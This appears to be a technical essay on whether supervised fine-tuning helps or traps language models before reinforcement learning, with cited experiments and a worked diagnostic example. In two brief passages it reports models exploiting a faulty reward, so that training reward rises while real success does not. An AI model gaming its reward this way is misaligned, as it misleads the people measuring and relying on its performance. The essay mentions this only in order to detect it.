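The two stronger models gained about 40 points from SFT, and the two weaker ones gained ten or less. Qwen3-4B-Base appears in both studies. SFT multiplied its final score by six on puzzles, but most kinds of SFT lowered its final score on mathematics. General strength therefore can't determine whether SFT helps. The deciding factor is more likely how often the model already succeeds at the task, as the theory of coverage would predict. Qwen3 could already solve many mathematics problems after pretraining, so SFT had less to add.

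Qwen3 might also have looked strong because it had already seen the benchmark problems. Kang and colleagues mention reports that test problems have leaked into the training data of models that many findings rely on. A model that has memorized the answers would seem to need no demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues' use of freshly generated puzzles reduces that risk, which is a reason to give their comparison extra weight.

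Even on mathematics, a capable model can benefit from the right demonstrations. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base reached its best final score after SFT on a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest solutions. Qwen2.5-7B did well from reward alone, but Ding and colleagues still raised its ceiling by almost four points with SFT on the full dataset. Poor demonstrations can make a model worse. In the PriFT experiments, ordinary SFT lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base from 29.9% to 23.2% before reinforcement learning began. Wang and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning directly on the base model, so it is unclear whether any of their four SFT versions was a better starting point.

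An engineer can answer that question for a particular model and task by running reinforcement learning both with and without SFT, but the runs have to be long. Kang and colleagues warn against stopping early and picking the model that is ahead, because the one that improves fastest at first may not finish with the highest score. To use less compute, they suggest running reinforcement learning in full from a few SFT versions, fitting a line from a predictor to the final scores, and using the line to choose among the rest. With a line fitted to only three versions of Llama, pass@64 explained about 80% of the variation in the final scores of the other 13, compared with 48% for SFT accuracy.

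## How to tell which mechanism is at work in a training run

Training runs that stop improving look much the same whatever the cause. An engineer first has to determine whether imitation did any harm, because a learner with less imitation might have stalled at the same level or lower.

### Looking for a crossing

The comparison needs at least two runs, one with the full amount of imitation and one with less or none. Both should use the same total computation, including the imitation phase. If their performance curves cross and the run with less imitation finishes ahead, imitation trapped the other learner, compared with using less of it. If the curves don't cross, either imitation helped or the runs were too short.

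A run that improves quickly at first may still finish lower, because a curve's speed and its ceiling can vary independently. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same S-shaped curve that Ding and colleagues fitted to their runs. In a hypothetical example, a run that begins with imitation starts at 40%, approaches a ceiling of 62%, and makes half its gain in 200 updates. A run without imitation starts at 5%, approaches 75%, and makes half its gain in 1,000 updates. With the curve's exponent B set to 1, the first run leads by 56% to 28% after 500 updates and by 60% to 52% after 2,000. The two meet at 61% after about 4,000 updates, and the second leads from then on. Khatri and colleagues found similar reversals between reinforcement learning methods, some of which looked better with little computation but worse with a lot.

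A ceiling estimated by fitting a curve to a short run is weak evidence of a trap if performance is still climbing. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, but only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling. Performance typically levels off late, beyond the computation budget of most runs. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the computation in mathematics but less so in coding and planning.

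Some real comparisons show no crossing. In *Player-1* (2026), a nine-billion-parameter model learned to play video games. Over 100 steps of reinforcement learning, its success rate in Minecraft rose from 17.67% to 51.67% with SFT first, and from 12.67% to 16.67% without it. Imitation helped over those 100 steps, but the run without SFT may still have been on its initial plateau. *GUI Exploration Lab* did find a crossing between one pass of SFT and longer SFT.

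*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided 20,000 examples of protein function prediction between SFT and reinforcement learning in eight ways. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect predictions. It rose from 0.77 with no SFT to 0.95 with 4,000 SFT examples, but fell to 0.88 with 16,000 and 0.28 with SFT alone. Equal numbers of examples don't mean equal computation, though, because reinforcement learning usually samples several answers to each.

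In theory, longer imitation doesn't have to worsen the final result. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple learner that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and earns a reward only if all of them are right. SFT corrects each decision separately, so the learner starts earning rewards sooner. In this model, longer SFT also improved the final result. However, the learner gives one fixed answer to each input and builds on features that never change, so it has no variety to lose and its features can't become harder to train. The analysis therefore shows what to expect when those two traps are absent.

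The curves should plot success on held-out tasks, not training reward. Jin and colleagues describe a run without SFT in which training reward kept rising but the success rate stayed low, because the model had learned to exploit the reward.

### What each mechanism predicts

A crossing shows that imitation did harm, but not how. Sun found that starting reinforcement learning from the last SFT checkpoint gave noticeably worse accuracy than starting from an earlier one, and attributed this to an overly narrow starting policy. But damaged weights would have produced the same two scores.

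The table lists what the mechanisms described so far predict for a stalled run. "Reward too rare" describes a learner that has had too little imitation, so it belongs with the ways imitation helps. Experiments have tested only some of these predictions.

| Measurement | Reward too rare | Lost options | Convention | Copied mistake | Lost plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with identical rewards | Nearly all, and all wrong | Many, some all right and some all wrong | More as play settles | Many on the problems it affects | Can be few |
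| Entropy at the handoff and after | Often high, with little change | Low, and stays low | Any level, then falls | Low at the mistaken step | Any level |
| Pass@1 against pass@k | Both near zero | Close together | Little use, since reward depends on partners | Close together on affected problems | Can stay far apart |
| Gradient size against weight movement | Small gradient | Small gradient | Large gradient until play settles | Small gradient on affected problems | Large gradient with little movement, or little of either |
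| Separately trained runs | Begin to improve at very different times | Miss the same answers if they share a start | Cooperate if they share human data, and may clash if they don't | Share the mistake if they share demonstrations | All learn slowly |
| A known error | Fails in many different ways | Repeats wrong answers, which need not match the demonstrations | Keeps a habit that pays with its current partners | Keeps the demonstrators' error | Corrects any error slowly |

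The first four measurements can all miss a mistake that the reward accepts. The groups look all right and accuracy looks high, so someone has to read the answers to find it. The convention column comes from situations like the A-and-B game, so it applies only when the reward depends on other learners or on people.

### Two kinds of identical group

The share of groups with identical rewards is easy to record, because GRPO already computes the rewards. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that this share early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy across 245 configurations. But the configurations differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, each of which could affect final accuracy in other ways too.

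Their second experiment is better evidence of a cause. When all the answers in a group scored the same, they included a few invented rewards in the group's average. If all eight answers are wrong, the invented rewards raise the average above zero, so every answer gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely. The change raised accuracy by four to six points, which suggests that groups with identical scores had been limiting the models' progress.

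A high share of groups with identical rewards can also be a good sign. In one GRPO run on mathematics problems, with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found identical rewards in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. The paper treats the rise as a worsening failure, but a model that is mastering its problems would show the same trend. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that, after training, groups with identical rewards clustered where nearly every attempt succeeded. Engineers should therefore count all-right and all-wrong groups separately, because a share of 60% at the end of a run could mean that the model reliably solves most of its problems or that it still fails most of them.

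### Large gradients or small ones

Lost options and lost plasticity differ most in the size of the gradient. A policy that has lost options produces more identical groups, so its gradient shrinks. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, by contrast, the heavily trained model had larger gradients than the moderately trained one, yet its weights moved less.

That pattern favours lost plasticity, but a small gradient is consistent with both explanations, because the Atari agents that lost plasticity also had almost no gradient. Weight movement is a poor guide by itself, because under AdamW a small but steady gradient can move the weights nearly as fast as a large one.

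A fairer test is to compute the gradient only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers, using the same number of groups from each run. If the stalled run's gradient is normal on those groups, the shortage of mixed groups explains why its overall gradient is small. If it is still abnormal, the network itself may be the cause.

### Two agents that looked alike at the handoff

The usual measurements taken between imitation and reinforcement learning can miss a difference that matters later. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained agents that type commands into a terminal. Their 50,000 demonstrations alternate between an agent's commands and the terminal's replies. Ordinary SFT trains the model to produce the commands and uses the replies only as context. They also trained a second version of each agent on the same demonstrations to predict the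 replies as well as the commands. Both versions then went through the same 135 steps of GRPO, which did not train them to predict replies.

With Qwen3-4B, the two versions began reinforcement learning with similar reward and entropy. But late in training, entropy kept rising in the version that had learned to predict replies, while it fell and only partly recovered in the other. The table gives success rates in percent before and after GRPO.

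| Test | SFT on commands only | SFT on commands and replies |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks, pass@1 | 4.5 → 5.6 | 4.4 → 7.2 |
| Terminal tasks, pass@16 | 16.9 → 18.0 | 18.0 → 19.1 |
| Code editing, pass@1 | 1.4 → 9.7 | 1.0 → 13.9 |

The second version scored slightly lower at pass@1 on both tests, so anyone choosing by that measure would have rejected it. Its lead at pass@16 on the terminal benchmark amounts to only one task out of 89. The gap in code editing is stronger evidence, at 4.2 points over 225 tasks with a standard error of about 0.9. However, the reported errors cover repeated attempts by the same trained model and don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

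After GRPO, a Qwen3-8B agent trained to predict replies had a lower pass@1 than one without that training (11.0% versus 12.3%) but a higher pass@16 (27.0% versus 23.6%). It also had higher entropy. Zhang and colleagues raised the other agent's sampling temperature until the two entropies matched, but that agent's scores changed by at most 0.7 points and it solved no new tasks. Entropy alone therefore doesn't explain the difference.

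Less common measurements did separate the versions before reinforcement learning. Ordinary SFT had made the model worse at predicting replies. The ratio of the gradient of its error on replies to the gradient of its error on commands was about 41, compared with about 0.5 in the other version. The 8B model was also more confident in its commands after ordinary SFT, with an average gap of 7.00 between the scores of its two most likely tokens, compared with 6.56 in the other version.

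Even these clues didn't predict the outcome of every run. A third 8B version learned first to predict replies and then to produce commands. At the handoff, its entropy was almost the same as that of the version that learned both together (0.704 against 0.706), and its commands were nearly as flexible, with a gap of 6.65. But it lost entropy during GRPO, and its final pass@16 was 23.6%, the same as after ordinary SFT. Zhang and colleagues argue that learning commands and replies together leaves the model better prepared to explore. The jointly trained model may have kept more useful alternatives, or its weights may have been easier to improve, but the experiment doesn't show which.

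### Supplying what the learner is missing

Changing one suspected cause at a time gives stronger evidence than taking a measurement. The simplest change is to supply rare actions, either by sampling 64 or 512 answers to each problem instead of eight or by adding known correct answers to the groups.

If learning resumes, correct answers were too rare. The experimenter can check whether imitation made them rare by sampling from the model before SFT, or after less SFT. If that model produced correct answers more often, imitation made them rarer. If it never produced them, they were probably missing all along. If most groups now contain both right and wrong answers but the learner still hardly improves, rarity is not the main obstacle, and lost plasticity becomes a more likely cause.

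A copied mistake should fade once the learner also samples correct alternatives. If it doesn't, either the reward doesn't penalize the mistake or a KL penalty keeps the learner from moving away from it. Sampling the other action more often won't change a convention, so the test for one is to pair the learner with different partners. If the learner switches when its partners do, it was following the convention because they were.

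A test that adds answers the policy didn't generate needs a control, because training on them is partly more imitation. Giving the same answers to a learner with less SFT shows how much any learner gains from them. Raising the sampling temperature avoids the extra imitation but makes both good and bad answers more common.

Starting the learner partway through a task tests whether it can't reach the important situations or can't learn from them. The experimenter restores a saved state or pastes in the beginning of a correct solution. If success jumps when the starting point moves past a certain step, that step is the obstacle. It may be a rare action or the place where a copied mistake usually occurs, and reading the failed attempts should show which. If the learner then also improves from the normal start, its network can still learn. If it earns mixed rewards from the later starts but barely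 improves, that is evidence for lost plasticity and against lost options. Failure close to the end may also mean that the learner has forgotten skills. If the obstacle is a convention shared with other players, starting partway helps only if those players have already committed to the alternative.

Lowering or removing the KL penalty tests whether it is keeping the policy near the demonstrators. The odds formula for the penalty predicts how far the plateau should move. For example, the learner that started at 5% and levelled off at 28% with β at 0.5 should reach 74% when β is halved. A shift of the predicted size is evidence that the penalty caused the plateau, while no change even at β = 0 is evidence against it. Without the penalty, options that SFT has made extremely rare will stay rare, following a convention will still be rewarded, and a network that has lost plasticity will still learn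 slowly. The experimenter should watch held-out success during this test, because removing the penalty also makes it easier for the learner to exploit a faulty reward.

### Changing the network and keeping its behaviour

Pulling weights back towards the base model, the repair tried in *When RL Fails after SFT*, changes the policy's behaviour along with its weights. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, found a way to change only the network. They freeze the old network, hθ, and add two identical copies of a new one with random weights. One copy trains and the other stays frozen. For an input x, the output becomes

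hθ(x) + hnew(x) − hfrozen(x).

If the old network gives an action a score of 2.3 and each new copy gives it 0.4, the total is still 2.3, because one copy's score is added and the other's is subtracted. If training then raises the added score to 0.9, the total rises to 2.8. Adding the copies doesn't immediately change the agent's behavior, and the number of trainable parameters stays the same, but part of the learning now happens in fresh weights.

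To diagnose a plateau, the experimenter takes a saved copy of the stalled agent and continues training it with and without injecting the new weights. Nikishin and colleagues did this with agents playing 57 Atari games. In Phoenix, injection doubled the stalled agent's final score, which showed that the network had caused the plateau. In Assault, injection made no difference to the stalled agent because the problem was exploration. At around 2,800 points, that game begins to require an action that hadn't mattered before, and the agent wasn't finding it.

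Injection should do little for lost options, since it doesn't make a rare action any more likely. It also shouldn't dislodge a convention, or a mistake that the reward or the penalty supports. If injection helps, then, that points to lost plasticity. If it doesn't, the result is less conclusive, because Nikishin and colleagues replaced only the last two of five layers, and the problem may lie in the earlier ones. They also didn't test the method on agents that had begun with imitation, or on transformers, the type of network used in language models.

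*Distillation* replaces every layer by training a fresh network to reproduce the old policy's probabilities. The new network then goes through the same reinforcement learning. If it improves past the point where the original stalled, the old weights were the problem. If it stalls at the same level, the cause is something it inherited from the old policy, such as missing options, a convention or a copied mistake. Igl and colleagues proposed distillation in 2021 for agents that had lost the ability to generalise, as Nikishin and colleagues note.

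The copy has to match the original policy even on rare actions. An action with probability 0.0001 hardly affects the copying error, yet raising that probability to 0.01 could end a plateau without any change in plasticity. The experimenter should therefore check that the copy's entropy and pass@k match the original's before reinforcement learning resumes. For a language model, a fresh network would need pretraining again. Copying into the pretrained model takes less compute, but the copy may regain options that SFT had removed, and any plasticity lost in pretraining would remain lost.

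### Faults that look like traps

Several ordinary problems, including a poorly chosen learning rate, can produce the same plateau or crossing. A rate that suits a lightly trained model may be too high for a heavily trained one, so the rate needs to be tuned separately for each starting model. In the Atari experiments, injection helped more at higher learning rates, which suggests that the rate also affects how fast the network loses plasticity.

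Numerical precision can matter as much as the method. Khatri and colleagues raised a fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. If two runs differ in such a setting as well as in SFT, the setting could explain a nine-point gap between them.

Small test sets produce false crossings. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a ranking that changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500. Verma also advises anyone whose reward is stuck at zero to check the program that extracts the final answer, since a bug there can cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

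Benchmark contamination may have made Qwen3 seem to need no demonstrations, and it can also make SFT look harmful. If SFT disturbs test answers the model has memorized, the score falls and SFT appears to have removed an ability to reason. Testing on newly generated problems avoids both errors.

### A plateau from symptom to diagnosis

Suppose a team gives a model four passes of SFT on mathematics solutions and then 1,500 updates of GRPO, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Accuracy on 1,000 newly written problems reaches 46% after 600 updates and then barely moves. For comparison, the team trains another copy of the original model with one pass of SFT and 2,400 GRPO updates. Each pass of SFT takes as much computation as 300 updates, so both runs use the equivalent of 2,700 updates.

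| Total computation, in updates | Four passes of SFT | One pass of SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 34% | 30% |
| 1,800 | 46% | 43% |
| 2,700 | 47% | 58% |

The run with extra SFT starts ahead of the one-pass run, but it stalls and finishes 11 points behind. That gap is about five times its standard error, and repeating both runs with two more random seeds gives gaps of 9 and 12 points. Other learning rates raise the stalled run by at most two points. Extra SFT has therefore trapped this model, compared with one pass.

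At the plateau, 72% of groups have identical rewards, with half of those groups all correct and half all wrong. Entropy and the gradient are both low. These measurements suggest lost options, though an unresponsive network could also have a small gradient. The other mechanisms are easier to rule out. Training uses no KL penalty and no partners, so neither can be the cause. The team also reads 100 wrong answers from each run and finds errors known from the demonstrations in six answers from one run and five from the other, so copied mistakes don't explain the gap between the runs.

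The team then returns to the two models at the handoff and draws 256 answers from each to 200 hard problems, chosen before any training. The model with four passes solves 24 of them at least once, and the model with one pass solves 124. If all the problems were equally hard, those counts would mean success rates of about 0.05% and 0.38%, so the extra SFT would have made correct answers nearly eight times as rare. About one in 250 groups of eight answers would then contain a correct one for the four-pass model, compared with one in 33 for the one-pass model.

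To test whether the network can still learn, the team gives the stalled model the first third of a correct solution to each hard training problem. The model then succeeds 25% of the time, so 90% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. After 300 more updates, its accuracy on test problems without this help rises from 47% to 55%. The team also copies the stalled policy into the pretrained network and checks that entropy and pass@k match. When GRPO resumes without partial solutions, the copy stalls at 48%.

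Lost options explain the plateau, so the remedy is less SFT or more practice from partial solutions. If accuracy had stayed at 47% despite the mixed groups, and the copy had climbed well past that, the likely explanation would have been the weights.
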